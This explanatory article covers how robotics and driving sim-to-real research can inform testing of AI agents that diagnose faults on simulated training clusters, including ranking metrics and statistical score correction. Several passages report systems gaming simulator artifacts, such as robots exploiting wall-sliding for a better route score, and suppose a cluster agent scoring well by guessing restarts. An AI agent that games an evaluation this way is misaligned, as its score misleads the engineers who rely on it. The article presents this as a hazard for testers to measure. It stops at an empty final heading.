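# What robot and driving simulators teach about testing AI agents on simulated computing clusters

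## Simulated clusters and the gap between simulation and reality

A simulated cluster stands in for the many linked computers that train a large AI model. Engineers use it to test software that would be expensive or risky to try on a real cluster. That software now includes AI agents, which are language models that read logs, run commands and act on the results. Robotics and self-driving researchers have relied on simulators for far longer, and they have seen many systems do well in simulation but worse, or just differently, in the real world. Their experience can help engineers judge how well an agent's score at repairing a simulated cluster predicts its performance on a real one.

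### A training job that hangs

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mycroft*, describe the kind of failure such an agent would face. During a training run, one GPU, the type of processor that does most of the arithmetic, became defective. Almost at once, every process in the job stopped, waiting on the network. No machine raised an error or printed anything. After ten minutes, a timer in the communication software ran out and the job crashed, leaving no evidence of which machine was at fault. Engineers ran a range of offline tests, but the problem did not recur until they had trained GPT-2, a small language model, on several machines for more than six hours.

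The silence follows from how these jobs work. A large job runs on many nodes, which are separate computers, usually with several GPUs each. Every GPU has its own worker process, called a rank. Each rank computes a share of the problem, and the ranks then pool their results through collective communication, in which all members of a group exchange data and none can continue until the data it needs has arrived. Deng and colleagues give an example with four ranks. Rank 0 sends slowly, so rank 1 has to wait for it. In the next step rank 2 waits for rank 1, and in the end all four finish late together. If rank 0 stops completely, all four stop, and the stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds, so that every machine shows the same symptom.

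To find the cause of a failure, an agent has to work from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself. When a job hangs, the logs are empty, but other evidence may exist. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with sixteen machines where the useful evidence is the stack trace, a list of the functions a process is currently executing. Machines 0 to 11 have finished their work and moved on. Machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive data, machine 14 is trying to send, and machine 15 has stalled in a collective operation. The last four belong to one group, so the repair system removes all four and restarts the job without working out which one is broken.

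The builder of a simulated cluster decides which telemetry the agent gets, and the difficulty of the task depends a good deal on that choice. Mycroft, Deng and colleagues' tracing tool, records what happens inside the collective operations, and in 60% of cases at ByteDance it identified the GPU at fault within 20 seconds. *CCL-D* (2026) reports diagnoses within six minutes from a similar kind of probe. An agent that can read such traces has a much easier task than one with ordinary logs.

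### Why not test on real clusters?

Agents are tested on simulated clusters mostly because other people are using the real ones. Jia, Xi and colleagues (2026) write in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* that production jobs occupy the majority of GPUs, leaving hundreds or even tens for development and debugging, while reproducing a fault may take the same thousands of GPUs that ran the original job. Testing agents increases the demand because a language model does not act the same way every time, so each fault needs several attempts. An agent with the authority to remove machines can also bring down a healthy job.

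*InnovatorBench* (2025) is an exception to this scarcity. It includes an environment in which an agent sends commands to several computers and runs experiments across them, though its tasks are research rather than repairs. Most tests of software agents are much smaller. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *DistDebug-Bench* that existing benchmarks largely use settings such as self-contained Python modules and leave distributed systems under-examined.

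### Four kinds of simulated cluster

A *software model* calculates how a cluster would behave. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025), such a program takes a description of the training workload and hardware, estimates computing and communication delays, and returns figures such as the time per training step. It can model ten thousand GPUs without needing that many real ones. But it doesn't run the cluster's software, so an agent has no machine to log into, and a GPU hangs only if someone has written that failure into the model.

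Even the timings can be far off. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling*, found errors of up to 73.64% in average job completion time for simulators that ignore competition for the network or apply a fixed penalty for it. The simulator in *LiveR* (2026) came within 5% of measurements on 32 GPUs, but its purpose was to predict behaviour on up to 1,024 GPUs, and the 32-GPU testbed was too small to check those predictions. Simulators are also hard to compare by their published errors because, as *LM-SimBench* (2026) points out, developers validate them on different workloads, platforms and performance targets.

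*Mocked hardware* replaces the devices beneath real software. *Maya* (2025) describes an emulator that intercepts a training program's calls to its GPU and returns plausible answers, for instance about free memory, so that unmodified code runs with no GPU present. *Revati* (2026) applies the idea to systems that serve language models to users. It replaces each collective operation with a barrier, where each process waits for the others, which preserves the order of events without moving data. *Cnuas* (Janjua, O'Connell and Penica, 2026) emulates network adapters and switches, so that programs pass through the same layers of drivers as on a physical rack. The paper states that it does not aim to match the speed of physical hardware, and no physical measurements yet support its timing model.

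An agent on a mock of this sort would find familiar commands and drivers. Testers could also easily stage a hang by holding one process back from the barrier. But the GPU in Deng and colleagues' case misbehaved only after hours of real training, and a fault like that cannot arise in a mock that skips the arithmetic.

*Replayed telemetry* gives the agent a recording. AcmeTrace, for example, is a public collection of scheduler logs, monitoring data and failures from production language-model jobs. *TraceBench* (2026) is close to this kind: agents work in a sealed container with a terminal and a set of Python libraries, and have to attribute a problem in time-series data to its root cause. A production recording keeps the mess of a real incident, including the irrelevant alarms, but the agent's actions can't change what it observes next, as they would in a closed-loop test. A replay of the hung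 job would consist of ten quiet minutes and a timeout. The engineers made progress by starting new jobs until the fault returned, which an agent can't do in a replay. An agent also can't easily regenerate evidence that nobody captured. *DDBench* (2026) notes that running a single process again doesn't consistently recover the runtime signals of a distributed system.

The remaining option is a *small live system with injected faults*, where the software actually runs and the tester breaks something on purpose. *NetArena* (2025) runs a whole cluster inside one virtual machine using Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across machines. The tester introduces a network misconfiguration, the agent issues commands, and the environment runs them and reports the new state of the connections, which keeps the loop closed. *NetArena* says the setup "fully replicates the behavior of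 a real Kubernetes cluster", but this is hard to accept for anything that depends on hardware or scale, since all the "machines" share one computer.

Shrinking a system removes some faults altogether. Jia and colleagues give the example of stragglers, the slow ranks that hold up the rest. Stragglers arise when many copies of a model have to synchronise, so a test reduced to a single copy has none. Wan and colleagues report errors in training code that small-scale tests miss. A shrunken system also lacks the natural mix of faults, because the tester can inject only failures that somebody has thought of.

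Some recent systems combine these approaches. PrismLLM (Jia and colleagues) runs a few ranks on real GPUs and replays the rest around them. Its average error in iteration time was 0.58% on workloads of up to 2,048 GPUs, but it draws its stragglers from distributions that the user supplies. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) replays one rank on one GPU, but first needs traces from a real distributed run. Labelling such systems simply "real" or "simulated" is too coarse. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in driving research, where a real car may drive among virtual traffic. It classifies each experiment by whether the road scene, the other road users, the sensing, the localisation, the vehicle's motion and the control computer are each real. A similar classification would suit clusters, with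 the faults, the telemetry, the timing and the effects of the agent's actions as the components.

### Where the reality gap got its name

The sim-to-real gap, or reality gap, is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the corresponding real situation. The term comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that develops robot controllers through repeated selection and mutation. This takes thousands of trials, which are slow to run on a physical robot, so researchers wanted to use simulators. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs which worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones.

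Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested how well behaviour evolved in simulation carried over to a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They evolved small neural networks in simulation to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp, then loaded them onto the robot. The simulated sensors and motors had either no random noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or double that amount. They did five evolutionary runs for each task and noise level, and scored out of ten how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated one. The average scores for obstacle avoidance were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For approaching the lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and the samples small, but in both tasks the match was closest with realistic noise.

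The individual failures are more instructive than the averages. One controller from the noiseless simulator scored well by circling the arena with turns of exactly ninety degrees. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted out of the pattern and hit things, because the controller was blind on one side. Too much noise in the simulator also caused failures. A light-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator needed random jolts to push its sensor readings over a threshold, so on the less noisy real robot it jittered from side to side and made little headway. Jakobi and colleagues had carefully built their simulator from measurements of this particular robot, but evolution still produced controllers that relied on the simulator's errors.

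### Three questions about the gap

People ask at least three different things about simulators, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another.

The first concerns transfer, or whether a policy trained in simulation works in reality. (A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which a robot or agent chooses its next action.) In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) said that a controller crosses the gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, whether or not it behaves as it did in the simulator. He then evolved a controller for a Khepera robot to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction accurately. It treated the maze as an endless corridor and randomly varied the sensor readings at the junction from trial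 to trial, so that no controller could depend on them. The evolved controllers worked robustly in a real maze, which shows that transfer does not require a faithful simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the same point about modern robots in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, where they say a policy can succeed if it is robust to the differences between the two environments.

In testing, predictivity is how well a score in the simulator forecasts the score in reality. Jakobi's maze doesn't show whether it does, since he set out to avoid any such comparison. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the "reality gap", which is the difference between the two environments, from the "performance gap", which is the difference between one policy's scores in them. For a language-model agent that has never trained on the simulated cluster, predictivity matters most. A simulator could score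 every agent too high and still be useful if it ranked them correctly, and there are standard ways to measure that.

Another concern is exploitation, where a system earns its score from simulator artifacts, meaning features with no real counterpart. The ninety-degree turns are an early case. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, mention simulated robots that "explode", breaking their own joints because this throws the body forward at high speed. They also report a result that links exploitation to predictivity. For the controller with the best simulated score, the simulated score and the score on a real four-legged robot differed by more than 100%. The difference was under 10% when they used a few real trials to learn where the simulator was trustworthy and selected controllers that stayed within those limits.

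So how well a simulator predicts real performance depends on which policies people run in it and how they chose them. A simulated cluster might predict real performance quite well for agents developed without it, but stop doing so once developers start tuning agents to score higher on it.

### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead a tester. It creates false confidence when it is easier than reality and misses failures the real system would have, and false alarms when it reports failures that never occur in reality, leading engineers to investigate defects in the simulator.

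Cluster tests can produce both false confidence and false alarms. An agent tested only on a miniature cluster without stragglers may pass every test and still not know how to handle one. A false alarm could come from mocking the GPU communication library. Some serving software sends its scheduling instructions through that library, so a mock that moved no data would break the software. *Revati* handles this case specially. With a cruder mock, the software would fail for a reason that doesn't exist on any real cluster, and an agent that couldn't repair it would unfairly lose marks.

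False alarms usually do less harm than false confidence, because an engineer who tries to reproduce the failure on real machines will find that it doesn't occur, while nobody has a reason to check an apparent success. The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the total score. Suppose an agent fixes 70 of 100 faults on the simulated cluster and 70 of the same 100 on a real one. The scores match, but up to 30 of the faults it fixed in simulation could be ones it failed to fix on the real cluster, with an equal number of errors the other way. A tester would have to compare the results fault by fault to notice.

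## What a score from an imperfect simulator can establish

An agent that repairs 80% of the incidents on a simulated cluster may well repair fewer on a real one, and the score alone doesn't show how many fewer. The simulator might still rank several agents correctly. Engineers can also run some of the incidents on real machines and use the difference between the two sets of results to correct the simulated score. Roboticists have statistical methods for both ranking and correction, which engineers can use to calculate how much real testing each still requires.

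### Right order, wrong level

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that engineers should judge a simulator mainly by whether differences between methods in simulation hold up in reality. Their measure, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), needs a panel of agents that have all run in both places. If agent $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores:

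$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the panel's averages. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means the agents lie on a rising straight line when plotted, even if their simulated scores differ from their real ones.

Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the agents' ranks instead of their scores. With $n$ agents and no ties it simplifies to

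$$\rho_S = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both measures wanting and added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Whenever the simulator puts two agents in the wrong order, the violation is the real gap between them. MMRV takes the worst violation for each agent and averages over the panel:

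$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|r_i-r_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise, so lower values are better.

The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for five agents on a real cluster and on four simulated ones.

| | Real | Easy | Scrambled | Near swap | Far swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 92 | 52 | 57 | 60 |
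| Agent B | 58 | 90 | 50 | 61 | 53 |
| Agent C | 50 | 85 | 54 | 50 | 55 |
| Agent D | 47 | 82 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Agent E | 45 | 81 | 51 | 45 | 45 |
| Average | 52 | 86 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| SRCC | | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMRV (points) | | 0 | 12.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The easy simulator overrates every agent by more than 30 points, but a team using it would still choose the right one. The scrambled simulator has exactly the right average and is off by at most 8 points for any agent, yet a team using it would pick agent C, which is 10 points worse than agent A. Robot simulators do show the first pattern, in which the scores are wrong but the comparison is right. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, yet the comparison between policies held.

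The last two columns show why Li and colleagues wanted another measure. Each simulator reverses one neighbouring pair, so Spearman's correlation is 0.90 for both. But one reverses agents A and B, which are only 2 points apart in reality and could easily have been reversed by chance in a real test, while the other reverses B and C, which are 8 points apart.

SRCC has a different weakness, because it depends on how much the agents in the panel vary in ability. If a simulator's error differs from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 5 points, SRCC will be about 0.95 when the agents' real abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only about 0.51 when that standard deviation is 3 points. A cluster team could therefore get a high SRCC by including a few obsolete models in the panel, and learn nothing about whether the simulator can separate the two agents the team is choosing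 between.

Easy simulators cause a related problem. If all five agents scored 100% in simulation, SRCC would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero. MMRV would be 8 points, the average gap between each agent's real score and the best real score.

### Correcting a score with paired tests

Ranking is no help to a team that has one agent and wants to know how often it will work. For that, the team needs paired tests, in which the agent faces the same incident on the simulated cluster and on a real one. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent solves an incident in reality and 0 if it fails, and let $f$ be its result on the simulated copy. Averaged over all incidents, it is always true that

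$$E[Y]=E[f]+E[Y-f].$$

Simulation alone can estimate the first term on the right, and it can do so cheaply. The second term is the simulator's average error, and estimating it takes real runs, though perhaps not very many. With $N$ incidents run only in simulation and $n$ run in both places, the estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

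where $f'_j$ are the results on the simulation-only incidents.

The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combined a machine-learning model's predictions with a smaller set of trusted measurements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robots under the name SureSim. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) used the same estimator for fine-grained robot manipulation.

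A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average. If the simulator's scores are 30 points too high, the first term includes those 30 points and the second term subtracts them. The method's assumptions are about how the testers choose and match the incidents.

Both sets of incidents have to be random samples from the population that the team cares about. This is hard even for robots. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects for a robot arm to pick up. No large collection exists in which every real object has a matching 3D model, so they took the objects for their extra simulated runs from a public library of 3D models and had to treat the two sets as samples from the same population.

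This difficulty is worse for clusters. If engineers write the 400 simulation-only incidents themselves and take the 40 paired ones from production, the estimate mixes two populations, and the correction does not remove the difference. The paired incidents are also likely to be the ones that somebody could reproduce. Deng and colleagues' defective GPU, which failed again only after six hours of training, might never be included in the sample. If the engineers instead inject faults into real machines, the estimate is valid only for the faults they can inject.

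Each simulated incident has to be a copy of a real one, judged by the same standard for success. Whoever builds the copy should finish it before seeing how the agent did on the real incident, and should not drop pairs because their results are inconvenient. Otherwise the measured error will be smaller than the true error.

The correction applies only to the agent used in the paired runs. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that SureSim's correction would need recomputing after retraining, because a retrained policy gets into different situations. A cluster agent's correction would presumably also need recomputing after a change of model or a substantial change to the prompt.

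### A worked example

An agent solves 320 of 400 simulated incidents, or 80%. The team then draws 40 more incidents at random and runs the agent on each one in both the simulator and the real cluster. The agent solves 31 in the simulator and 22 on the real cluster. The average difference between the real and simulated results is $(22-31)/40=-22.5$ percentage points, so the corrected estimate is $80-22.5=57.5\%$.

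The agent scored 77.5% on the simulated copies of the 40 paired incidents, close to its 80% on the other 400. Comparing these scores is a quick check on the sampling, because a large gap would have suggested that the two sets came from different populations.

The width of the interval depends on how the results line up incident by incident. Suppose the agent solved 21 incidents in both places, 10 only in simulation, 1 only in reality and 8 in neither. The differences then have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 0.230, and the simulated results have a variance of 0.16. The standard error of the estimate is

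$$\sqrt{\frac{0.230}{40}+\frac{0.16}{400}}\approx 0.078$$

so an approximate 95% interval is 57.5% plus or minus 15 points, or 42% to 73%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs. If the team could run a million simulated incidents instead of 400, the interval would hardly change.

The simulator alone gives 80% plus or minus 4 points. That interval is very probably wrong, and more simulated runs would narrow it without correcting it. The 40 real results alone give 55% plus or minus 16 points, so adding the 440 simulated runs shortened the interval by less than half a point on each side. That is little benefit for so many runs, even if each one takes almost no resources.

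The average also hides rare disasters. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that estimating a mean is only one part of validation and that the worst outcomes need separate attention. If the agent never shuts down a healthy job in 40 real incidents, the team can be 95% confident only that it does so in fewer than about 7% of incidents overall.

### How many real runs the simulator saves

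The simulated results helped so little because the formula gave them full weight. When simulated and real results vary by the same amount, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only if their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. Luo and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars and four-legged robots, use an adjustable weight $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu_\beta=\bar Y+\beta\,(\bar f'-\bar f)$$

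Here $\bar Y$ and $\bar f$ are the average real and simulated results on the pairs, and $\bar f'$ is the average of the simulation-only results. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the estimate above, and $\beta=0$ ignores the simulator. With the best possible weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results across incidents. As $N$ grows, the fraction in front of $\rho^2$ approaches 1, so unlimited simulation multiplies the variance of a real-only estimate by $1-\rho^2$.

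In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.48 and the best weight is about 0.51. The estimate becomes 56%, with an interval from 42% to 70%. This is an improvement, but the interval is still wide for 440 runs.

The number of real runs needed for a given precision falls by the same factor as the variance. If $\rho=0.45$, then $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and 80 paired incidents give the same precision as 100 real incidents alone. (With only 400 extra simulated incidents, it would take 84 pairs.) A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of real runs needed by 9%, 0.7 by 49%, and 0.9 by 81%. The reduction in Badithela and colleagues' hardware trials was modest, at 20–25%.

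These formulas assume that the tester knows the best weight, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from the same few pairs. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) cites a proof that, with enough data, a well-chosen weight never does worse than real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that, with less data, estimating the weight adds error, so the simulator helps only above a certain sample size, which depends on the correlation. If the correlation is zero, the weighted estimate is always worse than real data alone.

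Badithela and colleagues also tested Luo and colleagues' intervals and found that they could contain the true value less often than they should, and that the shortfall grew as simulated runs were added. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of pairs, provided the scores have known limits. For a decision that matters, a team with only 40 pairs should probably use intervals like SureSim's, or fix the weight in advance using pairs from an earlier agent.

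It is possible to raise $\rho$ without changing the simulator. Luo and colleagues train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the situation. On a cluster, the features might include the type of fault and how many commands the agent issued. Pairs used to train the model can't also go into the estimate, but pairs from related tests can train it instead if the relationship between simulated and real results carries over.

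Another way is to run the agent several times on each simulated incident and average the results. Badithela and colleagues did something similar, averaging over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one. For language-model agents the gain could be large. Suppose the simulator is perfect and the agent has a 0.9 chance of solving each incident in one half of the set and a 0.3 chance for each in the other half. One simulated run per incident gives $\rho=0.375$, because luck affects both the simulated and the real results, and reduces the number of real runs needed by 14%. Averaging many simulated runs raises $\rho$ to 0.61 and the reduction to 37%. More simulated runs can't improve on that, because they don't remove the luck in the real runs. So a low $\rho$ does not by itself show that the simulated cluster is bad.

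### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

SRCC and $\rho$ both measure the correlation between simulated and real results. SRCC measures it across agents, using each agent's average score, while $\rho$ measures it across incidents for a single agent, so either can be high when the other is low.

If three agents solve 30%, 50% and 70% of incidents both in simulation and in reality, SRCC is 1. But the incidents each agent solves in simulation could still be unrelated to the ones it solves in reality, perhaps because a fault's difficulty in the simulator doesn't depend on its difficulty in reality. In that case $\rho$ is 0, and simulated runs can't replace any real runs in estimating any one agent's score.

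If a simulator gives the right result for 95% of incidents, and its errors are equally likely in both directions, then $\rho$ is 0.9 for an agent that solves half the incidents. But if all the agents on the panel score within a point of each other, these errors can easily reorder the agents and leave SRCC near zero.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) compared automatic scores for computer-written text with human judgments. The two agreed well about which systems were better, but their correlation across the individual outputs of one system was only 0.31. The saving in human effort depends on the correlation across outputs, and 0.31 would save less than 10%. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a prominent simulator study measured agreement across policies, not across episodes. A high SRCC across policies doesn't justify skipping most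 of the real runs for a new agent, because that saving depends on the correlation across individual runs.

### Picking the winner

So far we have assumed that the agent was chosen before anyone saw the scores. More often, teams test many agents and keep the one with the highest score, which tends to overstate that agent's ability. Suppose 20 agents are equally able, and the simulator's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score then goes to the agent whose error raises its score the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overstatement as the standard deviation times the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per agent. For 20 agents the expected maximum is 1.87, so the highest score overstates ability by about 9 points on average. The average overstatement is about 6 points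 with 5 agents and more than 12 with 100. Any error shared by all the agents would be added to this.

Real differences between the agents reduce the effect, because the top agent then wins partly on merit. If the agents' true abilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among 20 agents is overrated by about 4 points on average.

What a team can do about this depends on where the errors come from. Some of the error is sampling luck. The score of an agent that solves about half of 100 incidents varies by 5 points from one set of incidents to another. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses this kind of error on language-model leaderboards by shrinking the top scores and reporting a range of plausible ranks for each model. In one case the adjustment was 0.9 points. Testing the winner again on fresh simulated incidents would also remove this kind of error.

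Errors in the simulator itself are harder to remove, because a simulated cluster that happens to suit one agent's habits will suit them on fresh incidents too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example without random noise, in which an option chosen with a slightly wrong model is predicted to do about as well as the true optimum but has a real result of zero. Checking the option on held-out data does not reveal the problem.

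Training a policy in a simulator is also a search for the highest score, only over far more candidates. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result simulation optimization bias. Their setting has $n$ simulators with randomly drawn physical properties, such as masses and friction. If $J(\theta)$ is the true average performance of policy $\theta$ and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over the $n$ simulators, the bias is

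$$E\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta J(\theta)\;\ge\;0.$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the policy with the best true performance. Whichever simulators are drawn, the highest simulated score is at least as high as the simulated score of $\theta^*$, which on average equals its true performance. So the winner's score tends to be too high even when each policy's score is right on average. Choosing the best of the 20 agents is the same problem.

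*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a later review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, adds that the bias shrinks on average as the number of simulators grows. This assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulated cluster lacks stragglers, testing on fifty variants would not reduce the error caused by leaving them out. The bias arises even when no agent deliberately exploits the simulator, but agents that do so make it worse.

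The remedy is to choose the agent first and then run new paired incidents for the winner. Correcting all 20 agents with 40 pairs each and picking the highest corrected score doesn't work. The corrected scores in the worked example have a standard error of 8 points, so if the 20 agents were equally able and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 15 points too high. Using the same incidents for every agent would reduce this bias, because the agents would then share some of the errors.

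Simulator builders can make the same mistake. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest SRCC, measured on the same nine robot models. Some of the improvement was clearly real, since the chosen settings removed a flaw the robots had been exploiting. But because the final SRCC is the highest of 22, part of it may be due to luck, and finding out how much would require testing new models.

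### How many agents a validation study needs

Many simulator studies calculate a correlation from only about five policies. A simulator that picked one of the 120 possible orders of five policies at random would have a 4% chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or more with the real-world ranking, and a 12% chance of 0.7 or more. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies under several kinds of change to the task. For one simulator, the Spearman correlation was 0 when the visual appearance changed and 1 when the wording of the instructions changed. There may be a good reason for the difference, but it is hard to tell with five policies.

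Pearson correlations are no more reliable. Fisher's transformation, the usual approximation, assumes roughly normal scores and gives an SRCC of 0.91 from five agents a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.99. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 for five types of policy over seven tasks. The seven tasks make this stronger evidence than one correlation would be, but they can't make up for having so few policies. A somewhat larger panel can give a narrow interval if the agreement is nearly perfect. The correlation of 0.989 over eight policies in *RoboWorld* (2026) has an interval from about 0.94 to just under 1.

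A study of a simulated cluster also has to allow for noise in the real scores. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 points either way after 10 trials and by about 10 points after 100. This noise lowers SRCC however good the simulator is. If the agents' real success rates had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect simulator would have an SRCC of about 0.53 with 10 real runs per agent, 0.78 with 40, and 0.89 with 100.

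These figures give a rough size for the study. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance that its 95% interval for SRCC will lie entirely above 0.5, which is a modest standard. If the simulator is perfect, this takes about 34 agents with 40 real runs each or 13 agents with 100 each, which is about 1,300 real runs either way. If the simulator is good but imperfect, with a correlation of 0.9 before any noise in the real scores, it takes about 28 agents with 100 runs each, or 2,800 real runs. Giving every agent the same incidents would reduce these numbers somewhat, because a hard set of incidents would then lower all the scores together.

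For a single agent, by contrast, about 96 real runs are enough to measure its success rate to within 10 percentage points, or 77 with a simulator whose $\rho$ is 0.45. A full validation study therefore makes sense only for a simulated cluster that will rank many later agents. Teams with one or two candidates would do better to use their real runs to test those candidates. They should also publish how many real runs they did, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends, since most results for code-writing robot agents come with no paired real trials.

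The panel's composition matters as much as its size. Kadian and colleagues' nine models shared one architecture and differed only in their sensors and training settings. Cluster agents built on the same language model will tend to succeed and fail on the same incidents, so a panel of 28 agents made from four models with seven prompts each might provide little more evidence than four independent agents. It would also provide little evidence about a fifth model, which is probably the one the team wants to test.

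## Robots tested both in simulation and in the real world

Roboticists do paired tests by building the same scene in a lab and in software. The real runs are slow, so most studies cover only a few policies in one room or on one table. Even so, these tests have revealed simulators that produced poor rankings of policies, and in the best-known case the researchers worked out why.

### The robots that slid along walls

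The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition for navigation software, scored its entrants entirely in the Habitat simulator. A virtual robot started in an unfamiliar building, received the direction and distance of a goal, and had to drive there and stop. Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether differences between entrants would persist on a real robot.

Researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab room in three different layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the simulator Habitat. The simulated robot had the same body size and camera view as the real one, a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot, and the same code controlled both. Nine navigation models each attempted five routes per layout three times, for a total of 405 runs in the real room and 405 in simulation. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated runs took less than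 a minute.

Under the challenge's settings, all but one of the models reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The SRCC was 0.18 for success and 0.60 for a second score that also rewards short routes. On the second score, 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between simulation and reality.

Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the virtual robot drove into a wall, the simulator slid it along the surface, as many game engines do to make movement smooth for human players. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Some models had learned to use the sliding to get around obstacles. The route score encouraged this because it measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, so a robot that slid around a corner got credit for a shorter path that went through the wall.

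Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off, combined with different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. The challenge also had no random error, so only the collision rule changed. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five.

The probable reason is that sliding let a model make progress even when it kept bumping into things, so careful and clumsy models had nearly the same success rate. Once a collision stopped the virtual robot as it stops the real one, the differences between models showed up in simulation too.

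The challenge's settings also raised the scores of the six models, out of nine, that had trained without sliding and so had no chance to learn to exploit it. In a larger set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off cut the route scores of these six by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.27 for the three that had trained with it. A lenient simulator can therefore inflate the score of an agent that has never trained in it. Similarly, if restarting the wrong machine did no harm in a simulated cluster, an agent could do well by guessing until something worked, even though a wrong restart on a real cluster would kill a healthy job.

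The correlations are less certain than the explanation for them. With nine models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.55 to 0.75 for the SRCC of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the SRCC of 0.844. The result also depended on the quality of the scan, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the 3D model lowered the SRCC by 23%. A team that only wanted the best model would have chosen correctly with sliding on or off, because the model with the best real route score came first in both simulations. However, its lead in simulation was only 0.01 with sliding on and 0.06 with it off.

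The best setting had no random movement error, although Jakobi and colleagues got their best results with realistic noise. The two studies used noise differently. Jakobi and colleagues added it to the simulator in which their controllers evolved, while Kadian and colleagues added it to the test. Kadian and colleagues suspected that their noise model, which came from another group's measurements of the robot, didn't match conditions in their lab.

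### A general benchmark and a matched one

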